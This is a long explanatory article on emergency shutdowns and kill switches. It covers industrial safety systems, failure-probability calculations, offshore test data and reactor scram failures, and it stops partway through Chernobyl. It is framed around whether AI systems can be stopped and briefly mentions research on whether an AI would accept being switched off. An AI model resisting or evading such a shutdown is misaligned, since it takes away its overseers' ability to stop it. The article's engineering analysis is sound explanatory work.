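# Emergency shutdown under attack: how kill switches fail or are sabotaged, and whether AI systems can be stopped

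## What an emergency shutdown is and the ways it can fail

An emergency shutdown is a fast, forced stop of a machine or process, used when normal control is not enough. Oil platforms, chemical plants, trains, lifts and nuclear reactors all have one. A kill switch is the everyday name for any control that triggers such a stop, whether a red button on the machine or a remote command. In debates about artificial intelligence, the term covers any means of stopping an AI system that has become dangerous. An emergency shutdown is idle most of the time. An occasion when it is needed is called a demand, and by then it is often the last protection left.

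Many people get their picture of an emergency shutdown from films. In *WarGames* (1983), a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, is about to launch the American nuclear missiles by itself, and a general says, "Just unplug the goddamn thing!" Computational Complexity's *War Games* (2023), a blog post about the film, recounts an engineer's reply that the computers in the missile silos would treat the shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and launch. The blogger would unplug the silo computers too. A commenter replies that the characters do think of disarming the missiles, but there are over a thousand of them and no time.

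The shutdown in that scene depends on one plug and a person willing to pull it. Real plants spread the job across several systems. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes an offshore oil platform with several separate shutdown systems. One closes valves around a single piece of equipment. Another cuts the whole platform's main power, starts an emergency generator and closes valves across the site. This platform-wide system has levels, and the order to prepare for evacuation also triggers every lesser shutdown. Workers can start it from the control room, from several decks, and from points near the lifeboats and the helicopter deck, but many shutdowns start automatically.

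### From sensor to valve

A safety instrumented system automatically shuts a plant down when a reading passes a limit. It consists of sensors, a controller and valves or breakers, and is separate from the plant's normal controls.

A plant's control system normally keeps the pressure in a tank within bounds. Suppose a blockage downstream makes the pressure rise faster than the control system can correct. The safety system's pressure sensor sends its reading to the safety controller, the computer that triggers a trip. An alarm sounds for the operators when the pressure reaches the "high" mark. If the pressure passes a higher limit, labeled "high high", the controller switches off the signal to a small electrically operated valve. That valve then releases the air or hydraulic pressure holding the large shutdown valve open, and a spring closes the large valve, stopping flow into the tank. An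 electric machine uses a circuit breaker instead of a shutdown valve.

An automatic shutdown of this kind is called a trip, and it happens only if every link in the chain works. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns in its guidance on control systems that the valves, motors and contactors at the end of the chain are frequently its least reliable part. They are also the hardest to check from a distance. By Lundteigen's figures, self-tests catch 80 to 99 per cent of the dangerous faults in a safety controller and 70 to 90 per cent of those in a sensor, but often none of those in a shutdown valve. A valve can therefore stay seized for months while the operators' screens look normal.

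The separation from normal control matters because a fault in normal control may have caused the pressure to rise. Complete separation is expensive, so plants compromise. Lundteigen describes two shutdown systems that close the same large valve, each through its own small valve. If one small valve fails, the other system still works, but if the large valve sticks, neither system can close it. Under Norwegian rules, process equipment should have two independent levels of protection, usually the electronic system and a mechanical relief valve that the pressure itself pushes open.

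### Safe states, buttons and dead man's switches

An emergency shutdown must bring a machine to what engineers call a safe state. The international standard for process plants, as reproduced by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, defines this as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". The definition has to cover more than a stopped machine that can do no further harm, because stopping some machines is dangerous. Lundteigen's examples include an aircraft, which should continue to the nearest airport, and certain chemical processes, which should run until a reaction is complete. Where no single state is safe in all circumstances, designers choose the one that suits the most critical mode of operation and accept the risk in the others.

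A fail-safe system stops when it loses power or signal. The tank's shutdown valve is fail-safe because pressure holds it open and a spring closes it, so a cut cable or a dead compressor shuts it. An emergency stop button is also fail-safe if its circuit carries current all the time, because a broken wire then interrupts the current just as pressing the button does. The silos in *WarGames* are the opposite, or fail-deadly, because silence triggers a launch. Some equipment cannot be built to fail safe, so designers have to add batteries, stored pressure or a second communication line to keep it able to act.

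A dead man's switch applies the fail-safe idea to the operator. The machine runs only while somebody holds a handle, presses a pedal or stays attached to a cord. Its weakness is that it detects only pressure. In the Waterfall train disaster south of Sydney in 2003, the driver died of a heart attack and his body kept the pedal down. Many trains now also have a vigilance device, which sounds a signal at intervals and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond.

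To use an ordinary stop button, somebody must notice the danger, judge that it is serious enough, get to the button and press it, while an automatic trip needs only a reading beyond a limit. Engineers compare the two by their probability of failure on demand, the chance that the shutdown does not work when it is needed. HSE's guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action about one time in ten. It allows a claim of one in a hundred at best, where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These are planning assumptions, and real crews will vary. A failure rate of one in ten is just short of what the international standard requires of the weakest automatic safety function it accepts.

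Most large machines can be stopped by a button as well as automatically, since a person may see a danger that no sensor measures. Nuclear engineers call the sudden shutdown of a reactor a scram, and the entry *Scram* by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers both manual and automatic shutdowns. Norwegian rules for offshore platforms also require that the control room can bring the platform to a safe condition without relying on any programmable part. Engineers meet this requirement with a panel of separately wired buttons.

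### Voting, missed stops and spurious trips

Because any one sensor can fail, engineers install several and use voting to handle disagreements. The controller trips when at least K of the N sensors report danger, so it still works with N − K dead sensors. Two out of three is a common choice, and some arithmetic with invented figures shows why. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of being stuck when danger arises and a 1 per cent chance of reading falsely high when there is none. Suppose also that faults in different sensors are independent.

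| Sensors that must report danger | Chance of a missed stop | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | about 2% |
| 2 of 2 | about 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

With two sensors, a designer can make either a missed shutdown or a false one less likely, but only by making the other error about twice as likely. A third sensor reduces both risks, because either error then requires two faults at once.

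Designers care about the right-hand column because a spurious trip, one with no real danger behind it, can also do harm. The international standard classes a fault that leads to one as a "safe failure". That label suits a tank better than a car, because an airbag that goes off needlessly on the road can make the driver lose control, as Lundteigen points out. In a factory, the usual result is lost production. Fail-safe equipment makes spurious trips more frequent because it stops for every power cut and loose wire, and plant owners accept this for the sake of safety.

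This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that faults are unrelated. A technician who calibrates all three sensors wrongly defeats the vote, and so does a flood that reaches all three cables. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several redundant parts at once. If such a cause struck once in a thousand demands, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a missed stop, more than three times the 0.03 per cent from independent faults. To guard against this, HSE advises using different technologies, separate cable routes and separate power supplies. It describes identical control processors that monitor each other as extremely vulnerable to common-cause failures.

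### Five ways a stop can fail

An emergency stop can fail because it does not act, it acts too late, nobody can reach or use it, an attacker disables it, or an attacker sets it off.

When an emergency shutdown does not act, the cause is usually a fault that existed before the emergency, such as a seized valve, a blocked pipe to a sensor, or a bypass that a maintenance crew forgot to remove. Regular tests find such faults, and HSE says the chance of failure depends critically on how often the plant runs tests and how much they can reveal. A test that changes the controller's output without moving the valve does not check the part most likely to fail.

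A shutdown that works can still act too late. Detection, decision and stopping must all fit between the first sign of danger and the harm. A slow sensor delays detection, a large valve takes time to move, and a human decision may take longer than both together. This is the general's second problem in *WarGames*, where he could in principle disarm each missile, but not a thousand of them in the minutes he has.

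People fail to use a working shutdown for many reasons. Fire or gas may block their way to the button, which is why platforms have buttons in many places. They may also not know they should press it. HSE warns of alarm floods, in which a disturbance sets off more alarms than an operator can act on, and the operator can easily miss the one that calls for a shutdown.

In a disabling attack, someone makes the shutdown system unable to act while it still appears to work. The intruders behind Triton, malware discovered in 2017, reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. Reliability calculations offer little help here because they assume faults are random, while an attacker can choose which part to sabotage and when. All the safety functions in one system share its controller, so anyone who alters the controller also bypasses the voting between sensors. HSE's guidance lists changes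 to software or settings among the dangers of remote diagnostic connections, though it mainly addresses accidents.

A triggering attack misuses a working shutdown to stop a machine that should be running. Fail-safe design makes this easier because an attacker can cause the stop by interrupting the power or the signal, without access to the controller. Designers therefore face a trade-off between the two kinds of attack, since every extra button, remote command or automatic limit makes the stop harder to disable but also gives an intruder another way to trigger it.

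Even a stop that works on time may not end the danger. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after a scram, and the NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* lists a backup water supply to carry this decay heat away. Some chemical reactions also need cooling, stirring or a dose of inhibitor, a substance that slows the reaction, long after the operators have closed the valves. HSE separates passive protection, such as cutting the power or isolating a tank, from active protection, which has to keep operating. Active protection depends on electricity, water and air, so the loss of one supply can defeat several safeguards together, and a switch that cut everything off would be the wrong design for a plant that needs active protection.

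### AI terms and the evidence

Applying these ideas to AI requires three terms. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs or actions. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on computers and networks.

The evidence on failed shutdowns is uneven. Operating records are the best guide to ordinary faults because they track real equipment in use, but many shutdown systems are needed less than once a year, so operators learn little from a single plant's records. Reliability calculations fill that gap, but they are only as good as their assumptions about testing and whether components fail independently. Accident investigations give the fullest account of causes, often drawing on physical evidence and witnesses. Because they cover shutdowns that failed,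 they cannot show how often shutdowns succeed.

Evidence about attacks is thinner. Forensic investigators can establish what an intruder reached and changed, but they usually have to infer the intruder's aim, and victims have reasons to keep quiet. Design analysis can show that an attack is possible without showing that it is likely. The record of actual AI shutdowns is short and relies heavily on developers' own accounts. Mathematical work on whether an AI system would accept being switched off is rigorous about idealised agents but much less certain about existing systems. Laws are the easiest of these sources to check, but they specify who may order a stop, not whether the order would work.

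## How often emergency shutdowns fail, by calculation and by record

Because demands are rare, engineers calculate the probability of failure on demand from how often the equipment develops hidden faults and how often somebody tests it. Self-tests reveal some dangerous faults at once, and a crew can repair those within hours. The calculation mainly covers the faults that self-tests miss, which go unnoticed until the next test or emergency.

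### One channel

A channel is one unit that can do its part of the job alone, such as a single pressure sensor or a single shutdown valve. Let λ be the rate at which it develops hidden dangerous faults, and T the time between tests. Assume that the rate is constant and that every test finds and repairs whatever is wrong. At a time t after a test, the chance that the channel has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt when the number is small. The chance climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, and its average over the interval is

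(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand point out in their lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, that the same number is the share of time the channel is out of action. A fault that starts at a random moment lasts, on average, half the test interval.

Their example is a component that develops two hidden faults per million hours and is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours. This gives λT/2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088, or about one failure in 114 demands. On average, the component is dead for 77 hours a year without anyone knowing. The people who maintain it would hardly suspect this from their own experience. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that the component passes about 56 yearly tests before it fails one, and that a site with 25 such components should expect a failed test only about every second year.

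IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the bands for functions that act only on demand:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
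| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The example component's failure probability of 0.0088 puts it just inside level 2. But the bands apply to the whole chain from sensor to valve, and the failure probabilities of the links add up. If a sensor and a valve each have a failure probability of 0.0088, together they have one of 0.0175, which is level 1 even without counting the controller.

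### Proof tests and partial-stroke tests

The T in the formula is the interval between proof tests, in which a crew operates the equipment to check whether it still works. For a shutdown valve, a full proof test means closing it completely and often checking whether it leaks when closed. Testing twice as often halves the probability of failure, but closing the valve usually stops production, so owners have a strong reason to test less.

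A partial-stroke test is a compromise. The valve moves part of the way towards closed and then opens again while the plant keeps running. This reveals a seized valve, though it cannot show that the valve would close fully and seal. If a partial stroke finds a share c of the hidden faults, the average probability of failure becomes

(1 − c) × λT(full)/2 + c × λT(partial)/2

where T(full) and T(partial) are the intervals of the two tests. Suppose that c is 70 per cent and the crew does a partial stroke every month. With a full test every year, the example valve improves from 0.0088 to about 0.003. If the owner uses the monthly strokes as a reason to close the valve fully only every three years, the result is about 0.0084, so nearly all the extra safety has gone into extra production.

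The partial test can also trip the plant if the valve travels too far, and some operators reportedly install the equipment and then leave it unused for that reason. Crews can prevent an accidental trip with a mechanical stop that keeps the valve from moving past a set point, but the valve cannot close in an emergency while the stop is in place.

Repairs can reduce protection more than the hidden faults they correct. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of channels, either of which can stop the plant. Each channel develops one hidden fault per million hours, is tested yearly and takes a month to repair. Hidden faults alone give a failure probability of about 0.000026. Disconnecting both channels for every repair while the plant keeps running adds about 0.0015, nearly sixty times as much. Repairs add nothing if the plant is stopped while they are done.

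### Redundancy and common causes

With two-out-of-three voting, the shutdown fails when at least two channels have failed. The chance that both channels in a given pair have failed averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval, and there are three pairs, so the total is (λT)². For three of the example components, this comes to 0.0003, nearly thirty times lower than for one alone.

That result assumes independent faults. The usual correction, called the beta-factor model, supposes that a share β of all hidden faults strikes every channel at once:

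((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

With β at 5 per cent, independent faults contribute 0.00028 and common-cause faults 0.00044, for a total of about 0.0007. With voting, the group is still twelve times less likely to fail than a single channel, which puts it in level 3. But the one fault in twenty that strikes all three channels accounts for about 60 per cent of the failures. Adding more channels of the same kind would not help much, because it would not reduce the 0.00044. In an exercise by Lundteigen and Rausand with a β of 10 per cent and a lower fault rate, common causes account for about 87 per cent of the failures.

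β therefore affects the result more than almost any other value in the calculation, and it is also the hardest to know because it describes rare events. Redundancy in one part of the shutdown chain also does little to make up for a weak part elsewhere. If a group of three voting sensors has a failure probability of 0.0007 and the single valve after it has one of 0.0088, the whole chain has a failure probability of 0.0095, nearly all of it from the valve.

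### Tests of shutdown valves in Norway

Norway has a long public record to set against these formulas. Since 2002, oil companies have reported how often their safety equipment fails in routine tests to the offshore safety regulator, now called Havtil, for an annual survey known as RNNP. Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026) contains these results for production platforms and subsea installations in 2025:

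| Equipment | Tests | Failures | Share failed | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.13% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.29% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves | 1,316 | 10 | 0.76% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1% |
| Downhole safety valves | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 2% |

A riser shutdown valve closes the pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and the platform. A blowdown valve releases pressure from the process equipment, and a downhole safety valve closes the well below the seabed. Valves fail far more often than detectors, which is consistent with HSE's warning about the end of the chain.

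From 2002 to 2025, the companies reported about 35,000 tests of riser shutdown valves and 469 failures, a rate of 1.3 per cent. The average probability of failure on demand, the chance that a valve would not have closed in an emergency, is about half that rate, or 0.007. This is because a test comes at the end of the interval, when the chance of a hidden fault has reached λT, while an emergency may come at any time, when the chance averages λT/2. If each valve was tested once a year, λ would be about 1.5 per million hours, close to the textbook's 2. The record thus supports the size of the figures that engineers put into the formula, at least for ordinary faults in single valves.

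The test record is much weaker evidence about any one platform or year. Ten failures in 1,316 tests are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 1.4 per cent, so even the national figure for 2025 does not show whether these valves meet the 1 per cent norm. The average platform made 19 such tests, so a single failure there gives a rate of 5 per cent.

Havtil also publishes the mean of the platforms' individual failure rates, which gives a platform with three tests as much weight as one with a hundred. Havtil's *RNNP 2024 summary report* (2025) gives this mean as 0.5 per cent for riser shutdown valves in 2024. In 2025 it was 1.6 per cent, although the companies found ten failures in each year. The mean rose because of where the failures happened, but a reader who saw only the mean would conclude that the valves had become three times worse.

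Failure rates still differ between platforms. Averaged over the years since 2005, the rate was above the norm for riser shutdown valves on 33 platforms and for blowdown valves on 43. Some of the variation is chance, and some may come from different test intervals, since a crew that tests less often should find more faults per test.

Failure counts that don't include the number of tests are even less useful. HSE's *Investigations into the immediate and underlying causes of failures* started from about 180 reported failures of riser shutdown valves in British waters, in tests and in real demands. The investigators could look for causes, and valve age was one theme, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports without knowing how often the valves had to close.

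### Blowout preventers

American data on blowout preventers have the same gap. A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves and rams on top of a well, which crews close when oil or gas starts to push up out of control. Companies must report failures of its parts to SafeOCS, a US government database. For 2017, they reported 1,129 component failures on 45 of the 59 rigs working in the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Maritime Executive's *GOM* (2018). A failed component does not necessarily disable the whole stack, and we can't calculate a failure rate from the count without knowing how many tests were run.

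Scheduled checks also find most of the failures before they matter. *SafeOCS, False Root Causes, and Blowout Repeats*, a consultancy's blog post, puts the share at 81.9 per cent between August 2024 and July 2025 (Clark, 2026). The reports are incomplete. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on the industry, fewer than half of the active operators and rigs with preventers at the surface sent any in 2020, compared with 85 per cent of rigs with preventers on the seabed. It also reports that no well fluids leaked in 2020 or the two years before. The preventers may be part of the reason, but the record does not show how often they were needed.

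Tetrahedron's *BOP Final Report* (1996), an older American study, compared blowout preventers tested at intervals of up to 7 days with others tested after 8 to 14 days, and found no statistically clear difference in failure rate. By the simple formula, doubling the interval should roughly double the share of failed tests. The study used a 99 per cent confidence level, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and the report cautions against applying the result to other intervals. Initial tests also failed more often than later ones. Assembly mistakes would produce that pattern, but the formula leaves them out because it assumes that faults appear at a steady rate.

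Norwegian operators do report the number of tests, and their figures show that a clean record can be a poor guide to later results. In 2015 and 2016, blowout preventers on production platforms passed all 6,593 tests. When n trials produce no failures, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.05 per cent. In 2025, preventers failed 16 of 2,915 tests, or 0.55 per cent, more than ten times that limit. The equipment may have become worse, or the reporting may have changed.

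### Reactor protection systems

Under the rule of thumb, more reliable systems require more observations. Establishing directly that a shutdown fails no more than twice in 100,000 demands requires observing about 150,000 demands without a failure. A hundred reactors with ten demands a year each would take 150 years to accumulate that many. Studies for the NRC therefore collected data on failures of individual parts and combined them in a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate the chance that the whole system fails.

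Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, reviewed about 15,000 events from 1984 to 1995 at American reactors built by Westinghouse. They estimated that, with the more common type of electronics, the automatic scram fails 2.2 times in 100,000 demands, with a range of 0.6 to 5.7. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1999), in a second *Reliability Study*, reviewed about 7,000 events at reactors built by General Electric and estimated 0.58 failures in 100,000 demands, with a range of 0.18 to 1.4. By these estimates, both systems meet the requirement for the highest integrity level. The Westinghouse system fails about 30 times less often than the voting sensors in the example, and the General Electric system about 120 times less often.

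Almost all the remaining failures are common-cause failures. They make up about 95 per cent of the Westinghouse figure and almost all of the General Electric figure, to which combinations of independent faults contribute less than 0.1 per cent. Nearly half of the Westinghouse figure comes from two identical circuit cards, one in each half of the system. In 1989, maintenance work damaged both cards at one plant while the reactor was shut down, and the staff found the fault before restarting it. The worst event at General Electric reactors came in 1984, when unsuitable seating material affected all the small valves that start the scram. The researchers believe that a rule requiring a tenth of the control rods to be tested every four months helped reveal such slowly developing faults in time.

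The studies estimate that a manual button prevents many of these failures. In the General Electric model, the operator fails to press it one time in a hundred. If the button had its own path to the control rods, it would prevent 99 per cent of the failures, but the calculated reduction is only about 55 per cent, because the manual signal passes through many of the same relays and cannot help if the valves themselves are faulty. At Westinghouse reactors the reduction is about 75 per cent, because the button bypasses the two vulnerable cards.

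These estimates deserve some caution. Earlier analysts had mostly expected the reactor trip breakers, which failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, to be the main weakness. In the operating data, the breakers contributed less than 10 per cent of the Westinghouse total, and the circuit cards contributed the most. The General Electric estimate is also lower than the one to three in 100,000 that analysts used before, mostly because the researchers found few events in which many redundant parts failed completely. Nearly the whole result therefore depends on the kind of event with the fewest examples. The data also exclude a failure at the Browns Ferry 3 reactor only four years before they begin, when 76 of the 185 control rods failed to go in.

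### The time budget

A failure probability is about whether the equipment acts, and a shutdown also has to act soon enough. The condition is a simple inequality:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until harm

Suppose a blocked outlet will burst a tank 90 seconds after the first abnormal reading. The sensor and controller need 5 seconds and the valve needs 20, so an automatic trip finishes with more than a minute to spare. An operator who has to read the alarms, call a colleague and decide may take two minutes, which is too long however fast the valve is. In this plant, the operator can back up the automatic trip only against dangers that develop more slowly.

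Each term varies from one occasion to the next, so the sum has to fit even on a bad day. Tests should have a time limit, because a slow shutdown valve can pass every test if the tester checks only that it closes. Norwegian operators set a time limit for watertight doors and count a door that closes too slowly as a failure, just like one that does not close at all.

Offshore drills give a rough idea of how long people take to respond to an alarm. In 2025, Norwegian platforms timed 1,371 drills in which everyone on board had to gather at emergency stations, and 92.6 per cent met the platform's own time limit. The limits ranged from 3 to 25 minutes, and the average times from 2.6 to nearly 22 minutes. Havtil sees no reason to expect people to be faster in a real accident. Gathering at an emergency station is a different task from pressing a stop button, but any plan that needs several people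 to respond to an alarm should assume that they will take minutes.

### An attacker in the calculation

Everything so far treats faults as accidents. Now suppose there is a chance a that an attacker has silently disabled the whole shutdown system. If P is the probability of failure from ordinary faults, the total becomes

a + (1 − a)P

For the group of three voting channels, P is 0.0007. If a is 1 per cent, the total is about 0.011, which is worse than the 0.0088 of a single channel nobody has attacked and moves the group from level 3 down to level 1. A single channel facing the same attacker would total about 0.019, so voting still reduces the total, but by a factor of less than two instead of twelve. A fourth or fifth sensor would make no visible difference. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual figure for any plant.

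In the beta-factor model, such an attack is a common cause that always strikes every channel. Unlike a flood or a calibration error, it also undermines the factor of one half in λT/2, which assumes that each proof test finds the fault and ends it. An intruder who wants the system to look healthy will try to make it pass the test, and the system may then go unprotected for years. More frequent testing, the standard remedy for hidden faults, is of little use if the attacker has prepared for the test.

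Averaging the probability of failure over a year also assumes that an emergency is equally likely on any day. An attacker who can both disable the shutdown and disturb the process can cause an emergency while the shutdown is disabled, when the probability of failure is 1 regardless of the yearly average. The attacker may also hide early readings, delaying detection until a working valve can no longer close in time to prevent damage.

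*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on software in safety systems, notes that the average probability of failure on demand was designed primarily for hardware, with its proof tests and repair times. For software, the chapter considers a constant chance of failure at each demand, regardless of how many demands came before. That may suit a programming error that only certain inputs trigger, but not an opponent who learns from each attempt.

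Engineers cannot get the missing number from test records, because these count only the faults that testers found, and a successful disabling attack is one they missed. Attackers also respond to defences and opportunity, so a decade without an attack may mean only that no one had yet found a reason or a way in. To keep the voting group within level 3, a would have to stay below about 3 in 10,000. Even if attacks came at random, as faults do, supporting that figure would take some 10,000 inspections that found no sabotage, each thorough enough to expose a careful intruder. Engineers therefore leave sabotage out of the failure calculation and deal with it in separate security reviews of what an intruder could reach.

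## Accidents in which the shutdown equipment failed

Test records show how often shutdown equipment fails but seldom explain why. Accident investigators reconstruct individual failures, sometimes to the second. Their reports on accidents at three nuclear reactors and one oil well describe crews who believed their emergency shutdown was ready for use and then found that it was not.

### Browns Ferry 3

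A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting them all stops the chain reaction. Browns Ferry 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, has 185 rods. During a scram, high-pressure water drives a piston that pushes each rod up into the core. The water on the far side of the piston escapes through an outlet valve into large, normally empty pipes called the scram discharge volume. Water from about half the rods' pistons drains into the pipes on the east side of the reactor, and the rest drains into those on the west.

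Early on 28 June 1980, the operators were shutting the reactor down to repair a leak. At about a third of full power they started a manual scram, the next step in the routine. The rods on the west side went in, but 76 on the east side stopped part of the way. The operators needed four scrams over 14 minutes to insert them all, as NRC (1980) reconstructed from the plant's computer and from interviews:

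| Time | Scram | Draining time beforehand | Rods still not fully in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:31:16 | First, by hand | none | 76 |
| 01:37:20 | Second, by hand | 94 seconds | 59 |
| 01:39:12 | Third, by hand | 53 seconds | 47 |
| 01:45:17 | Fourth, automatic | 160 seconds | 0 |

The rods stopped because the east-side pipes already contained water. The moving pistons pushed more water into the pipes until they were full, and the pressure on both sides of each piston became equal. Each time the scram was reset, a drain opened and let some water out, so the next scram pushed the rods further. In an NRC study, *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, Lanik (1981) calculated that the east pipes had about 150 litres of free space at the first scram, when they should have had over 1,100. The rods on that side could need about 260 litres for their strokes, not counting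 leakage.

Six level switches should have warned the operators about the water or tripped the reactor, but all six were on one small tank on the west side. The east pipes drained into this tank through about 45 metres of narrow pipe that dropped only half a metre. Water could leave the tank faster than it arrived, so the east pipes could fill while the tank stayed nearly empty. The designers had given every rod its own valves and supply of pressurised water, and had spread the four electrical groups of rods across the core. But about ninety rods depended on one set of drainage pipes, so a single fault there could hold back half the core's rods.

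The control room displays were little help. A blue light came on for every rod, but it showed only that the rod's two scram valves had opened. The operators tried to drive the rods in with the ordinary controls, but another protective system blocked them. That system enforces a fixed sequence of rod movements at low power, and the half-inserted rods were out of that sequence. Lanik found that the plant's emergency instructions contained no guidance for a failed scram.

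Instruments indicated that the first scram had stopped the chain reaction in the core as a whole, and the inspectors found no fuel damage. Lochbaum points out in *Fission Stories #107*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that a faster emergency might have ended differently. He also recalls that an official risk study in the 1970s put the odds of blocked discharge pipes interfering with a shutdown at less than one in 10 million. At that rate, there would be only a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event in 10,000 scrams. A blockage is the most likely explanation for the water at Browns Ferry, but nobody proved it, and workers who cut the drain line in six places found it clear.

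Lanik and his colleagues then noticed a worse possibility. Air pressure holds the scram valves shut, so that, as a fail-safe, a complete loss of air opens them and the rods go in. A partial loss might open the outlet valves only slightly. Water would then leak into the discharge pipes without moving the rods, and within a few minutes the pipes could have no room left for the water that a scram discharges. The same air failure that prevented a scram would probably also disturb the plant enough to require one. In January 1981, the NRC ordered plants of this type to install equipment that scrams the reactor automatically when the air pressure drops. It also required instruments that could detect water in the discharge pipes.

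### Salem 1 and the rule on failed trips

Salem 1, a pressurised-water reactor in New Jersey, uses electric power to hold its control rods above the core, and the rods drop when the power is cut. The power runs through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one is enough. On 22 February 1983, while the reactor was starting up at 20 per cent power, the water level in the steam generators fell and the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators had seen the levels falling and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later.

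Because the manual trip had worked, the staff focused their review on why it had been needed, missed the failed breakers and restarted the reactor. On 25 February, at 12 per cent power, the breakers did not respond to another trip signal, and this time 25 seconds passed before the operators stopped the reactor. Only the review after this second failure revealed the first, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of both events.

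Each breaker had two coils that could open it. The automatic signal cut the current to the undervoltage coil, which is fail-safe because losing power should release the latch. The manual trip did the same but also sent current to a second coil, the shunt trip, which works only when it has power. The undervoltage device's latch had jammed in both breakers, so the automatic signal failed to open them, and the manual trip stopped the reactor through the shunt trip coils.

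Both breakers jammed at once because the same people had maintained them in the same way. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* adds that workers had applied an unapproved lubricant after a breaker problem in January, which may have made the parts stick. Plants had already reported cases of one breaker in a pair failing, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a report on the follow-up. When that happens, the other breaker still stops the reactor, so staff can easily treat the failure as a minor repair, even though it may be their only warning of a fault developing in both.

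The NRC analysts put the chance of core damage at about 2.3 in 1,000 for each event. They assumed that operators fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten, and did not adjust the figure for the reactor's low power. How much time operators have depends on the plant. NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) cites calculations that, if nobody acts, the pressure passes its limit after about 100 seconds in a Westinghouse reactor and after 47 seconds in a Combustion Engineering one. The operators at Salem acted well within 100 seconds, but they were already standing at the right panel to raise the power. NRC staff thought that a safety case should not rely on operator action in the first ten minutes of an accident.

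Throughout the 1970s, the industry and the NRC had disagreed about how often a reactor trip fails. Published estimates ranged from 3 in a million demands to 110 in a million. After Browns Ferry and Salem, the NRC stopped waiting for agreement and in June 1984 issued a rule on what it calls an anticipated transient without scram, a fairly ordinary disturbance followed by a failed trip. The current text is in eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, from the online edition of the federal regulations. It requires equipment that is "diverse" from the normal trip system, meaning that it works in a different way and does not share the same parts:

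- Every pressurised-water reactor must have separate equipment that starts the emergency feedwater and stops the turbine. This limits the pressure if the rods stay out.
- Pressurised-water reactors built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, independent scram system.
- Boiling-water reactors must have an alternative way to insert the rods, an automatic stop for the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a system that injects a solution of boron, which absorbs neutrons.

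The rule does not require a second scram system at Westinghouse reactors such as Salem, where the failure happened, because their larger relief valves make them more tolerant of a missed trip. After the accident, Salem's automatic signal was also connected to the shunt coils, so that it would act on both devices, as the manual trip does. The alternative rod system for boiling-water reactors would not have helped at Browns Ferry either, because it releases the air that holds the scram valves shut, and those valves had already opened. Boron would have worked because it does not need the rods to move.

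One of the clearest improvements was that reactors needed emergency shutdown less often. Along with the rule, the NRC urged plants to reduce automatic scrams, and the average fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to 0.5 from 1997. According to the NRC, this alone cut the frequency of failed scrams by nearly a factor of ten.

### Chernobyl's emergency button

The shutdown did too little at Browns Ferry and Salem, but at Chernobyl 4, in Soviet Ukraine, it first raised the reactor's reactivity. Reactivity is positive when the chain reaction is growing and negative when it is dying away. The Chernobyl design, known as the RBMK, used graphite blocks to slow neutrons down, which keeps the reaction going. The cooling water mainly absorbed neutrons, so replacing it with graphite or steam raised the reactivity.

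Most of the control rods entered the core from above. Each had a long absorbing section with a graphite section hanging below it. When an operator withdrew a rod, the graphite replaced water in the channel, so reinserting the rod had a larger effect. But the graphite was only about 4.5 metres long and the core was 7 metres high, so a fully withdrawn rod left about 1.25 metres of water under the graphite, at the bottom of the core.

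In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the crew was preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps. They had withdrawn nearly all the rods to keep the reactor running at low power. The operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but later calculations put the number at about eight. The test began at 01:23:04, and at 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button on the foreman's instructions.

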